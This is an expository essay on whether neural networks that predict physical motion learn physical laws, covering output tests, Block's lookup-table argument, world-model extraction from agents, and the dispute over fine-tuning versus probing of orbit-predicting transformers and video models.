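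Rudolf Kalman proved a tighter result for linear systems in the early 1960s. Two linear systems with the same behaviour and no superfluous memory differ only by a change of coordinates. For example, a linear formula converts B's pair of numbers (height and velocity) into C's pair (height and previous height), and another converts them back. The outputs fix how many numbers the program must remember and what those numbers jointly determine, but not which coordinates it uses.

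This is of little use for the radar transformers. They receive a full second of marker positions at once, so the input contains the information that determines the velocities, and they need no memory to retain it. Good predictions show that they extract something related to speed from the input, but not that a velocity appears at any intermediate step.

### Block's machine

Philosophers know the gap between behaviour and inner process mainly from an argument about intelligence. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block argued against the view that intelligence is just the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He imagined programmers listing every conversation that can be typed in an hour and in which one party always replies sensibly. The list is finite because typing speed is limited. When a questioner types a sentence, a machine finds the listed conversations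 that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the questioner replies, the machine searches for conversations that begin with those three sentences, and it repeats this process for each later reply.

The machine would pass any one-hour test, but according to Block it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply in advance. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it. Some philosophers dispute this, but the question about physics needs only the weaker premise that two systems could behave identically in every situation, including those that never arise, and still work differently inside, as B and C already show.

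The obvious objection to Block's machine is its size. With 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences and a hundred sentences an hour, the list would contain about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, since he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. But logical possibility isn't enough when the question is how an actual trained network works, because a network has a fixed number of weights and may not have room for a complete table. In the radar study, the positions of the 53 markers amount to 159 numbers at each instant. If each number could take just ten values, there would be 10¹⁵⁹ combinations.

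This count exaggerates the difficulty, however, because human bodies take up only a very small fraction of those combinations, and a network could store a modest number of walking patterns and interpolate between them. The network's size therefore rules out an exhaustive table but not a coarse one. An argument from size also relies on more than the outputs, because the number of weights is a fact about the inside of the network. Block makes a similar point against opponents who amend their definition to exclude machines whose search grows exponentially. He argues that anyone who adds that condition has already conceded that the inner process matters.

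A particle simulation is another alternative process, besides a lookup table. Block describes a computer that calculates the path of every particle in a person's body and so types whatever that person would have typed. It solves the same equations repeatedly instead of storing a list of conversations, so it could continue for a decade as easily as for an hour. But Block thinks that when the person it imitates does philosophy, the computer would be calculating the motions of particles, not doing philosophy.

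### What finitely many tests certify

Moore's machines have finitely many states, and Block's typist can produce only finitely many conversations, but a physical law usually covers a continuous range. No one can test every speed at which a person might throw a ball, for example. Without a further assumption, a finite number of tests guarantees nothing about untested inputs. A network could match the law exactly at each tested speed and still be wrong by a metre halfway between two of them.

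The usual remedy is to assume that the error changes at a bounded rate. Let e be the difference between the height that the network predicts and the height that the law requires, and suppose that e changes by at most K for each unit of change in the input. If the error is no larger than ε at every tested input, then at a distance r from the nearest test

|e| ≤ ε + Kr

For the ball, suppose the tester keeps the starting point fixed and varies the speed from 0 to 20 metres per second. Under the law, each extra metre per second adds 0.1 metres to the next height. If the network's prediction changes by at most 0.2 metres for each extra metre per second, the gap between the prediction and the law changes by at most 0.3 metres. With tests every 0.5 metres per second, every speed is within 0.25 metres per second of a test. If the network is within 1 centimetre of the law at every test, it is within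 8.5 centimetres at every speed. To guarantee that it is within 2 centimetres, the tester would need about 300 speeds.

That is practical for one quantity, but the number of tests multiplies with each additional one. Three quantities at the same resolution would take 27 million tests. Covering the 159 marker coordinates at a single instant of the radar recording would take about 7 × 10⁴⁷ tests, even with only two values per coordinate.

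The tester also needs a value for K, which outputs alone can't supply. The steepest change in error between two tests shows that K is at least that large, but the error might change much faster somewhere in between. An upper limit has to come from the weights. In a simple network with layers of the form h = σ(Wx + b), each weight matrix can stretch the distance between two inputs by only a certain factor. If σ never increases distances, multiplying the factors for all the layers gives a valid limit, though it is usually far too high to be useful. Standard attention has no such limit if the inputs can be arbitrarily large, so the tester has to restrict their range first. A certificate of this type therefore depends on the weights as well as on output tests, even though its conclusion is only about outputs.

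Block also faces continuous inputs when he extends his argument from typed sentences to a robot with senses. He mentions a claim that no physical system can amplify without limit, so that rounding its inputs finely enough wouldn't change its behavior, but he doesn't rely on it because he doesn't know enough physics. He relies instead on the conceptual possibility of an intelligent being whose senses deliver only finitely many different signals in a given time, such as a Martian whose eyes send its brain grids of black and white dots. A robot with such senses could choose all its actions from a finite table. A limit on a physical law's rate of change has a similar effect over a bounded range, because a lookup table that interpolates between closely enough spaced entries can then match the law to within any chosen margin. A certificate based on such a limit therefore can't exclude a lookup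 table.

A statistical guarantee does not require K. If a tester draws n inputs independently and at random from some source, and the network passes on all of them, he can be 95 per cent confident that it fails on less than about 3/n of the inputs from that source. With 300 passes, that bound is about 1 per cent. But the guarantee covers only inputs from the same source, and it does not limit how badly the network fails when it does fail. The radar study's 2,416 test windows would also count as far fewer independent inputs, because each one-second window overlaps heavily with the next. Together they contain only about 300 separate seconds, all from one man on one walk.

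### Extracting a model from an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that anyone who can observe the choices of a sufficiently capable agent can work out how its environment behaves, without looking inside the agent. This may at first seem to contradict the results above, which all limit what outputs can show.

An agent here is a function that takes the history so far and a goal, and returns an action. A world model is an estimate of P(s′|s,a), the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. The term also has other meanings, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists uses that range from learned simulators to models that generate video. The definition used by Richens and colleagues describes how the state of the world changes, whereas the definition by Li and colleagues covers only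 its present state.

The theorem has three main assumptions.

- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Its probabilities don't change over time, and every state is reachable from every other.
- The agent observes the state completely and doesn't choose at random.
- For every goal with a depth of up to n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best chance that any agent could have. The depth is the number of sub-goals that the agent must achieve in order, such as "eventually reach this state" or "be in that state at the next step". A goal may also offer alternatives.

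Under these assumptions the agent's choices determine an estimate P̂ of every probability P, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

The method is to offer the agent bets on what will happen. Suppose a robot kicks a ball from a fixed spot and scores with probability 0.3, which the experimenter doesn't know. The experimenter has the robot choose between raising its left arm and then scoring at most k times in 100 kicks, and raising its right arm and then scoring more than k times. The robot's first movement commits it to one alternative, so it does best to pick the likelier one. At k = 29, the chance of scoring more than 29 times is about 54%, so a perfect agent raises its right arm. At k = 30, the chance of scoring at most 30 times is about 55%, so it raises its left. The experimenter sees the switch at 30 and estimates the probability as (30 − ½)/100 = 0.295.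 The experimenter needs only the first movement under each goal, so the robot never has to kick the ball. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome gives the whole model.

A hundred kicks correspond to a goal of depth 201, because each kick has two sub-goals (getting to the spot and kicking, then the outcome) and the arm adds one more. The bound on the error is then about 0.046 for a perfect agent and 0.065 for an agent that is half as successful as the best. The experimenter can therefore recover an accurate model even from a rather unreliable agent, if it can pursue long enough goals. Rare events are an exception. If the robot scored once in a thousand kicks, the experimenter would get an estimate close to zero, and an agent could do well on goals of this length without modelling the possibility of scoring.

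The choices of agents that optimize only for the next step reveal nothing about the probabilities of outcomes in their environment. Richens and colleagues prove this with an environment in which all actions have the same effect. Every choice is then optimal for a one-step goal, whatever those probabilities are.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. With goals of up to 100 repetitions, the average error was 0.156 for agents trained on 500 steps of experience and 0.032 for those trained on 10,000. Longer goals barely reduced the error, presumably because accuracy was now limited by what the agents had learned. The method worked even though every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. But these agents had an explicit model of the environment and used it to plan. The experiment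 therefore shows that the method can recover a model known to be there, but it doesn't test whether agents built without an explicit model acquire one in training.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed two of the restrictions. The agent may now choose at random, provided that δ is below one half, since otherwise it could toss a coin every time and reveal nothing. It may also observe the environment only partly. The theorem holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the goals refer to the real states, so the agent can achieve one without knowing that it has. After its first action it can move at random, and all its knowledge of the environment is in that first choice. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, it could be optimal without knowing the underlying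 environment.

### A function without a location

The theorem is consistent with the negative results because it recovers a function. The experimenter consults only the agent's policy, meaning its choice of action for every history and goal, so two agents with the same policy yield exactly the same model, however they work. One might store the probability of scoring and compute the odds of each bet, while the other stores only a table of which arm to raise for each k. The experimenter would recover 0.295 from both. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that their theorem establishes that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses one to plan.

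For a network that predicts physical motion, the theorem adds little, because its output is already an estimate of what happens next. Anyone can recover the rule x(t+1) = 2x(t) − x(t−1) − gΔt² from the predictions of B or C by varying the input heights one at a time. The theorem is surprising for agents because their outputs are actions, which don't look like predictions.

Richens and colleagues do argue that a capable agent's activations must encode a world model, since the policy is a function of the activations. This is right only in a weak sense. The experimenter obtains 0.295 by comparing the robot's choices under many different goals, and the activations produced under any one goal need only contain enough information to pick an arm. The full model is implicit in the network as a whole, and extracting it may require running the network thousands of times. A linear probe instead reads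 a probability from one layer during a single run, so the theorem does not guarantee that such a probe would succeed.

The behavioural method also has advantages over probing. It works without access to the weights, and it ties the accuracy of the model to the agent's measured competence, whereas a probe may need refitting for every new network. But an agent that has learned a good model might still plan too badly to reach the required competence, and the method could then miss knowledge that a probe would find.

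Richens and colleagues also criticize experiments that edit an internal representation and then check that the agent acts as though the world had changed accordingly. They argue that these experiments come close to assuming what they are meant to prove, because only an agent that already has a causal model would respond consistently. The criticism would be fair if researchers took the consistent response for granted, but they measure it and may find that it doesn't occur. In Liao and Cao's pendulum network, overwriting the energy produced no consistent response, even though a probe had recovered the energy perfectly.

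## Fine-tuning tests and the dispute over planetary orbits

Fine-tuning means training an already trained network a little further on a new, usually small, set of examples. It can test whether a network has learned physics, because a network that already works with forces should learn to output a force from very few examples. The tester doesn't read the network's activations, but the result still depends on what the network already computes, because the extra training modifies its existing weights. The best-known test of this kind used planetary orbits, and two other groups dispute its negative result.

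### The inductive bias probe

Many rules fit any small set of examples, so a learner must favour some over others, a preference called its inductive bias. A physicist given a few measurements from an orbit looks for a rule involving distances, speeds and masses. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) reason that a network that has learned Newtonian mechanics should favour the same kind of rule when it learns something new.

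Their test, the inductive bias probe, starts from a function φ that assigns a state φ(x) to every input x. For an orbit, x is the sequence of positions so far, and φ(x) consists of the masses and the current relative position and velocity. The tester invents a quantity y = g(φ(x)) and fine-tunes the network on a small dataset D of examples labelled with y to get a new prediction function m_D. The tester repeats this with many other invented quantities, starting each time from the original network.

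The simplest case is a counter that moves along a row of five squares. The network receives a list of moves, and the state is the square where the counter ends up. The tester labels each square 0 or 1 by tossing a coin. From the first square, "right, right, left" and "right, stay" both lead to the second, so a network that tracks the square should give these two lists the same label every time the test is repeated. It should also, reasonably often, give different labels to lists that end on different squares. Vafa and colleagues score the two requirements separately, with 1 for perfect and 0 for uninformative. A transformer whose predicted moves were always legal scored only 0.48 on the first and 0.68 on the second.

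For numerical quantities, the test measures how closely the predictions for two inputs agree across all the datasets:

Î(x, x′) = −mean over D of [m_D(x) − m_D(x′)]²

This is zero if the fine-tuned networks always predict the same value for both inputs, and more negative the more their predictions differ. Vafa and colleagues calculate the same measure, I*, for an "oracle", a simple learner that receives the true state instead of the sequence of positions. They then group pairs of inputs by their I* and average Î within each group:

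IB(s) = mean of Î(x, x′) over pairs with I*(x, x′) ≈ s

If the network extrapolates as the oracle does, IB(s) equals s. It should therefore give nearly the same prediction for two moments with nearly the same distance, velocity and masses, whatever invented quantity the tester asks it to predict.

Vafa and colleagues prefer their fine-tuning test to a linear probe for two reasons. A probe may recover several different descriptions of the state from the same activations without showing which one the network relies on. A probe's result can also depend on how the researcher writes the state down, whereas the fine-tuning test depends only on which inputs have the same or similar states.

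### A transformer trained on ten million solar systems

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million weights on ten million simulated solar systems, or about 20 billion tokens. Each system has a star and up to ten planets, with positions recorded every week or every six months. They divided each coordinate, from −50 to 50 astronomical units (one unit is the Earth's distance from the Sun), into 7,000 bins and trained the network to predict the bins for the next position.

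The transformer's predictions on new systems have an R² above 0.9999. Copying the previous position would score about 0.998 relative to each orbit's average position, so this figure is less impressive than it looks. But the transformer still predicts orbits extremely well by the standards of an output test. Its squared error is about 6,000 times smaller than that of copying when predicting one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller a hundred steps ahead.

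Orbits don't always contain enough information to identify the law of gravity. Yuan and Liu (2026) give the example of a circular orbit in *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* A force that weakens with the square of the distance and one that grows in proportion to the distance can produce the same circle at the same speed. To tell them apart, an experimenter could release an object from rest at twice the radius, where the second force is eight times as strong as the first. This ambiguity probably doesn't explain the transformer's results, because most of its training orbits were elongated (their average eccentricity was about 0.22) and so covered a range of distances.

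For the inductive bias probe, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned 100 copies of the transformer, each on 100 examples of a different linear function of the state. The copies extrapolated very differently from the oracle. Their predictions were often similar for orbits in very different states, and often differed when the states were very similar.

Next, the researchers fine-tuned the transformer to predict the gravitational force on the eight planets of our solar system. They supplied the true force at 1 per cent of the points, at most about ten per planet. The transformer predicted the forces at the other points poorly. An oracle that averaged the forces at the two labelled points with the most similar true states predicted them well.

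Finally, they fine-tuned the transformer to predict the strength of the force in about 9,000 systems with one planet each. They then applied symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that reproduces a set of numbers, to its predictions for other systems. They ran the search on five samples, which they call galaxies. In the formulas, r is the distance and m₁ and m₂ are the two masses.

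| Sample | Formula fitted to the predicted force |
|---|---|
| 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

The correct law is m₁m₂/r², up to a constant. The same search recovered this law from the oracle's predictions in all five samples, so the search could find the law when the predictions followed it.

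### What the strange formulas mean

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructed a different law for each sample, but the formulas don't support this. All five samples are random draws of 1,000 points from one test set, and a single fine-tuned network made all the predictions. That network is one function, so it can't apply a different law to each draw. The formulas probably differ because no short formula describes the function well, so the search returns whichever one happens to fit each draw slightly better. The sines and cosines appear because they were among the few operations the search could use. If m₁ is the planet's mass in solar masses, the second formula gives about 0.54 for every planet in the training data, because none exceeds 0.001 solar masses.

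A more serious difficulty is that a light planet's orbit doesn't depend on its own mass. A planet a thousand times heavier would follow the same path around the same star, but the force on it would be a thousand times stronger. Vafa and colleagues ignored the star's small movements in their simulations, so the recorded positions contain essentially no information about the planet's mass. The oracle received the masses directly. The fine-tuning data did include two labelled points from every test system, but the transformer would have had to remember those values and match them to the right system.

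Two of their other results avoid this problem, so they are better evidence against the transformer than the five formulas. In the solar-system test, they rescaled each planet's forces so that the largest was 1, which removes the effect of the planet's mass, and the predictions were still poor. They also trained a second transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, recording both bodies' movements around their common centre. The positions then reveal both masses, but the recovered formula was m₁/exp(r), also wrong.

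Even so, failing a test of extrapolation doesn't prove that a network lacks the law. Vafa and colleagues also gave three 2025 language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's positions and the strength of the force at ten moments, without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the models' predictions for the other moments were poor. All three could have stated Newton's law of gravitation if asked, so they evidently had the law in some form but didn't apply it here.

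### Reading the force from a frozen network

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that the transformer had learned the physics and that fine-tuning destroyed what it had learned. They propose PhyIP, which keeps the network frozen and fits a linear probe, Wh + b, to its activations h to estimate a physical quantity one time step ahead, with the same W and b at every step. They test the probe on out-of-distribution simulations, such as ones where gas cools at a different rate, and then use symbolic regression to find a formula that fits its estimates.

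They also derive a bound on the probe's error. Suppose that the network predicts the next state by adding a change g(h) to the present state x. If g is roughly linear, the change is Jh for some fixed table of numbers J. A small change Δx in the state changes the physical quantity by about ∇Φ(x)·Δx, where ∇Φ(x) gives the quantity's sensitivity to each part of the state. A fixed probe can't adjust to the sensitivity at each moment, so it uses the average. The expected squared error in the estimated change Δs then satisfies

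E|Wh − Δs|² ≤ C₁ε + C₂K²Var(x) + O(Δt⁴)

where ε is the network's own prediction error, K measures how quickly the sensitivity changes from state to state, Var(x) is the spread of the states, and the last term shrinks rapidly as the time step Δt gets shorter.

For a ball thrown straight up, potential energy is proportional to height, so its sensitivity is constant and K is zero. Kinetic energy is ½v² per kilogram, so its sensitivity is v, which is positive on the way up, negative on the way down, and zero on average over the whole throw. The probe in the derivation would therefore predict constant kinetic energy. A probe fitted to real activations might do much better, but the bound doesn't guarantee it.

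The bound is a reason to expect linear probes to work on accurate networks when K is small. It doesn't support Internò and colleagues' suggestion that a probe must fail on an inaccurate network, because it limits the error only from above. It also doesn't fit the orbit transformer well, since that network outputs scores for 7,000 bins rather than a change to add to the present state.

### Energy in simulated gas

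Internò and colleagues tested PhyIP on networks that predict the next state of three gas simulations. They estimated the total internal energy by applying the same linear formula at every grid point and adding up the results.

In a turbulent layer of cooling gas, the internal energy per unit volume, E, is exactly 1.5 times the pressure, P. Symbolic regression on the best network's probe gave E ≈ 1.48P, within 2 per cent of the true formula. The probe's own estimates were much less accurate, with an average error of about 37 per cent and a correlation of 0.83 with the true energy. The formula is presumably more accurate because fitting it averages out much of the scatter in those estimates.

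Pressure was also one of the network's inputs, so a probe of the same form, applied directly to the input, could recover the present energy by multiplying the pressure by 1.5 and summing the results. Internò and colleagues ran a raw-input control, which did worse than the probe of the network, with an error of 58.5 per cent. But that control had a separate coefficient for every quantity at every grid point, about 65,000 in all, and they fitted it to only nine simulation runs, so it probably overfitted. The recovered formula is therefore weak evidence that the network learned anything about energy.

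For the outer layers of a red supergiant star, the best probe had an error of 18 per cent. The recovered formula was E ≈ 1.45P + 0.42ρv², where ρ is the density and v is the gas's speed towards or away from the star's centre. Internò and colleagues treat the second term as a valid correction for the energy of motion because it has the right units. But their search penalized formulas with the wrong units very heavily, so correct units aren't independent evidence. The target was also the internal energy, which excludes the energy of the gas's overall motion.

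The same simulation provides a counterexample to their claim that accurate networks have readable physics. Two networks based on Fourier transforms predicted the gas more accurately than one of the convolutional networks, with prediction errors of 0.04 and 0.05 compared with 0.09. But their probe errors were over 90 per cent, compared with 26 per cent for the convolutional network.

The supernova simulation shows a weakness of fine-tuning as a test. All the networks predicted it badly, and the frozen probe had an error of 140 per cent. Full fine-tuning reduced the error to 18 per cent. Since the network could hardly have contained much information about supernovae beforehand, it must have learned to predict the energy largely from the fine-tuning data. A good score after fine-tuning may therefore reflect the new training more than the original training.

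### The disputed orbits

Internò and colleagues then repeated the orbit experiment with a transformer of the same size. They used several methods to try to predict the gravitational force in 50 out-of-distribution test sets.

| Method | Average error | Correlation with true force |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw input | 65.2% | 0.45 |
| Linear probe on frozen activations (PhyIP) | 24.5% | 0.91 |
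| Small neural network on frozen activations | 22.5% | 0.88 |
| Separate linear probe for each time step | 12.1% | 0.96 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer only | 45.3% | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 81.5% | 0.05 |

The frozen activations clearly contain something close to the force, and a linear formula can recover it much better from them than from the raw input. The table has no probe on an untrained transformer, so random layers might account for part of the improvement. Internò and colleagues also chose the layer, the tenth of twelve blocks, by its performance on the same 50 test sets. This makes the score slightly too favourable, but choosing among twelve layers can't explain a gap between 0.91 and 0.05.

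PhyIP also did poorly on parts of the real solar system, where the correlation was only about 0.4 for Venus and the forces on Uranus were wrong by about 70 per cent on average. The frozen probe also produced strange formulas, so any objection to the fine-tuned network on those grounds applies to both. The best of the probe's seven candidates was 0.1/r² plus a sine term, and the simplest was 1/(1/r + 1.16), which makes gravity stronger at greater distances.

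It is less clear whether fine-tuning destroyed the physics, because the two methods apparently used different training data. The frozen probe learned from 10,000 examples from the varied pretraining data, while the star always had the same mass in the fine-tuning data. Internò and colleagues themselves blame this narrow data for the damage, but a fair comparison would fit the frozen probe to the same narrow data or fine-tune on the varied data. Vafa and colleagues did fine-tune on thousands of varied systems when they predicted the strength of the force, and the result was still poor, so narrow data can't explain that failure.

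The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, also differed. Vafa and colleagues tried values up to 0.0005 for the force vectors and chose 0.0002. Internò and colleagues list 0.001, which is five times as high and could do considerably more damage.

Internò and colleagues looked for this damage directly. Fine-tuning changed the weights of the deeper blocks by about 10 per cent and made the activations there very different. Among the neurons that changed most, the highest correlation between any single neuron and the planet's speed or distance fell by about 0.15, while the correlation with mass didn't fall. They conclude that fine-tuning erased the distance, so the network could no longer express an inverse-square law. But a drop of 0.15 doesn't amount to erasure, and other neurons, or combinations of them, could still carry the distance. Fitting a linear probe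 for distance to the fine-tuned network would be a more direct test.

Later results suggest that fine-tuning does not erase everything a network learned. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained several orbit transformers of similar size in different ways, then fine-tuned each on 25 labelled forces per orbit. They scored the predicted force directions from 1 (exactly right) to −1 (exactly opposite). A plain transformer averaged 0.34, while one that used positions relative to the star and had also learned to predict changes in its own activations averaged 0.54. If fine-tuning destroyed everything, the original training should not affect these scores. However, each network was trained only once, and some networks may be easier to damage than others.

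### Ellipses or forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, accept that the original transformer failed to learn Newton's law and look for the cause in how Vafa and colleagues trained it. They begin with the 7,000 bins, each of which the network represents by its own list of 768 numbers, called an embedding. These lists start random, so the network has to learn from the data that neighbouring bins are close together in space.

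In the transformer that Vafa and colleagues released, a linear formula recovered the coordinates from the embeddings with an R² of about 0.86. If all the bins count equally, this corresponds to a typical error of about 11 astronomical units, more than the distance from the Sun to Saturn. A circular orbit becomes four fuzzy clouds in the recovered map. Liu and colleagues call this a "deal breaker", since a network can't compute the force without an accurate distance.

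To find out when a good map emerges, they trained small transformers on sine waves. With V bins and D training tokens, the quality of the map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × D^(−1.15) × V^(1.33)

so doubling the number of bins required about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. The improvement from extra data slowed down considerably when they used 7,000 bins.

Giving the network continuous coordinates avoids the problem. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found bins worked better. Liu and colleagues suggest that small errors accumulate when the network uses its own predictions as inputs. When they added random errors to the past positions during training, continuous coordinates gave more accurate predictions than bins at every dataset size they tested.

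These transformers still didn't represent the force accurately. In theory, two successive positions are enough to predict the next one if the star's mass is known, but a transformer normally receives a long history. Liu and colleagues therefore varied the context length, which is the number of past positions the network receives. They fitted linear probes for the strength and components of the force, and for properties of the planet's elliptical orbit, including the lengths of its axes and its orientation.

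| Context length | R² for force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

These are the best scores from any layer. Liu and colleagues call the first network Newtonian and the second Keplerian, after Kepler's discovery that planets move in ellipses. Between those two context lengths, the force scores fell and the ellipse scores rose steadily as the context grew.

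Longer contexts also gave lower prediction errors. This is plausible because fitting many positions averages out their errors, as the curve-fitting program did for the thrown ball. More accurate outputs are not always a sign of a more Newtonian network, since someone who compared these networks only by accuracy would choose the ellipse fitter over the one with the nearly perfect representation of force.

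However, the setup was simpler than the original. Every star had the same mass, so the force per kilogram depended only on the planet's position. The experiment therefore can't show whether a short context would lead a transformer to learn the full law, which depends on both masses.

The high force score is also less surprising than it seems. When the time step is short, the force per kilogram F satisfies

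F ≈ [x(t+1) − 2x(t) + x(t−1)] / Δt²

which is a linear formula in the two input positions and the predicted one. For a circular orbit of radius 1 in these data, it is accurate to about 0.3 per cent. Any accurate network that keeps both input positions alongside its prediction would therefore pass a linear probe for force on such an orbit. The formula is much less accurate when a planet on an elongated orbit swings close to the star, so the overall score of 0.999 isn't automatic. But a probe on the inputs and outputs together would show how much of it needs explaining.

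### Whether the two replies agree

The two replies examine different things. The R² of 0.86 is for the released transformer's embeddings, before the first layer. PhyIP's correlation of 0.91 comes from the tenth block of a transformer of the same size. The Newtonian and Keplerian scores come from separate networks, with continuous coordinates and a single stellar mass. The force can be readable in a later block even if the map in the embeddings is poor, because the layers in between can repair the map. Those layers must be able to distinguish nearby positions, or the transformer couldn't predict orbits so accurately. The poor map may make the force harder to learn, but calling it a deal breaker seems too strong.

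The replies report more similar results than their conclusions suggest. Internò and colleagues regard a correlation of 0.91, which corresponds to an R² of at most 0.83, as recovering the inverse-square law "with high fidelity". Liu and colleagues found an R² of about 0.9 in their long-context transformer and regard it as a failure to learn Newton's model. Both results suggest that a transformer with a long context contains an approximate version of the force. Whether that counts as having learned the law depends on how much precision one requires, and neither paper sets a threshold in advance.

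Neither reply shows that the network uses the force, because both rely on probes, and a probe can succeed on a network whose predictions are wrong. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, constructed such a case with a simulated cart that balances a pole. They used the true state as the internal representation and added random errors to the rule that predicts the next state. The probes' R² stayed at 1 no matter how inaccurate the predicted motion became.

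The same doubt applies to the label "Keplerian". For a given star, a planet's energy per kilogram determines the length of its orbit's long axis, so a network that encodes one also encodes the other in some form. Liao and Cao tested for energy in a network that predicts motion under inverse-square gravity. A linear probe recovered energy with an R² of 0.80, but overwriting the encoded value had no consistent effect on the prediction (a correlation of −0.02), as in their pendulum network. A long-context transformer's probe scores therefore don't establish that it uses the ellipse to average out errors, though it might well do so.

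Force is a more promising candidate because the next position depends on it directly. In the two-position transformer, a researcher could overwrite the force with half its value. For a planet at radius 1, the predicted position should then move outwards by about 0.02 units. However, Liao and Cao warn that if a quantity is a linear function of the output, overwriting it can move the output for algebraic reasons alone. Momentum is such a quantity, and overwriting it in their experiment moved the output in the wrong direction (a correlation of −0.71). Once the two earlier positions are known, the force is nearly a linear function of the next position, so an edit close to the output could produce the expected shift even if the network had not computed a force first.

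### What fine-tuning adds to an output test

Fine-tuning changes a network's weights, so two networks with identical outputs for every input can respond to it differently. In principle, it can distinguish programs that no output test can, such as the two thrown-ball programs, only one of which stores a velocity. The program that already computes the velocity would learn to report it more easily.

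The orbit results show that this extra information is useful in practice. Christou and colleagues' most accurate forecaster had less than half the position error of the network with the highest force score. Ranking the networks by forecast accuracy would have given the wrong order for how well they learn forces.

But the result of a fine-tuning test depends on choices that an output test doesn't involve, including the number of labels, the learning rate and which layers can change. The test also needs a comparison with an untrained network given the same fine-tuning. Without it, a pass could come entirely from the new examples, as it may have for the supernova.

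Vafa and colleagues made this comparison for the board game Othello. Pretraining on the game didn't improve either of the transformer's two inductive bias scores. One stayed at about 0.70 and the other fell from 0.84 to 0.62. But when they trained transformers with and without this pretraining to predict which player had more pieces on the board, the pretrained one was right 96 per cent of the time and the other 75 per cent. Pretraining had clearly taught the transformer something useful about the board that the inductive bias probe didn't detect.

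## Probes: reading physical quantities from a frozen network

Linear probes avoid the side effects of fine-tuning. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) fitted probes to every layer of networks trained on video. They argue that these networks contain nothing like the variables of a physics engine. Their measurements reveal a lot about how the networks represent motion, but I don't think the measurements support a conclusion that strong.

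### Engines and shortcuts

A physics engine is the part of a video game or simulator that calculates how objects move. It stores a short list of numbers for each object, such as its position, velocity and mass, and updates them all with the same rules. The engine uses these same numbers to predict where a ball will land or whether a tower will fall.

Cognitive scientists disagree about whether people reason in a similar way. In 2013, Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum found that a simulator with slightly uncertain block positions predicted people's judgements about the stability of towers quite well. Critics such as Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus point to judgements that seem to need no simulation. For example, people can tell that water will stay in a closed bottle without knowing the bottle's exact shape. On this view, people use different shortcuts for different questions.

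Either account could also explain a network's success on output tests. V-JEPA might have passed the surprise test of Garrido and colleagues by tracking each object's velocity or by using separate cues for each kind of impossible event. An engine-like network should have a compact representation of velocity that it uses for many purposes, while a network that relies on shortcuts need not have one.

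### A moving ball and impossible videos

Joseph and colleagues studied V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2, two models that learned by filling in hidden parts of videos. V-JEPA 2 predicts activations, as V-JEPA does, while VideoMAE-v2 reconstructs pixels. The smallest V-JEPA 2 they tested has 24 layers, with 1,024 activations at each position. It divides a 16-frame clip into eight time steps of two frames each, and each time step into a 14-by-14 grid of patches.

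Some probes classified IntPhys videos as possible or impossible. In the impossible ones, an object vanishes, changes shape or jumps to a new place. Other probes estimated the motion of a simulated ball, seen from above as it crosses a frictionless floor in a straight line. The ball moves at constant speed in 392 videos, which combine eight directions, seven speeds from 1 to 7 metres per second, and seven starting positions. In another 280 videos, it accelerates from rest.

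For the main probes, the researchers averaged each layer's activations over all patches and time steps. They fitted a linear formula to the averages from four-fifths of the videos and tested it on the rest, rotating which fifth they held out. A probe for direction can predict the sine and cosine of the angle, which avoids the drop from 360 degrees to zero.

### The jump a third of the way through

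In the early layers, the plausibility probes were right about 50 per cent of the time, no better than chance. About a third of the way through the network, their accuracy jumped to between 85 and 95 per cent, then fell again towards the output. Probes could read speed and the size of the acceleration from the early layers, but could not read direction until the jump. Joseph and colleagues call this part of the network the Physics Emergence Zone.

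The tasks that show the jump all depend on how a scene develops over time. A probe for detecting shuffled frames showed it, but probes for counting objects, classifying images and recognizing everyday actions did not, so the jump isn't a general effect of depth.

Later layers can't add information about the video, so the jump must come from a change in how the network encodes the direction. In the early layers, each patch holds only a fragment of the information, tied to its own place in the picture. From layer 8, a probe can read the direction from a single patch, and a probe trained on one half of the picture begins to work on the other half.

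A probe can score moderately in the early layers even if those layers don't detect motion. A ball moving right is, on average, further to the right during the clip than one moving left. With the speeds and starting positions in these videos, a linear formula based only on the ball's average position would predict the sine and cosine of its direction with an R² of roughly 0.35. Position may explain more in other datasets. In *V-JEPA-LM* (2026), a probe on SigLIP, a network that processes still images, identified the direction of motion 97.4 per cent of the time, compared with 98.8 per cent for V-JEPA.

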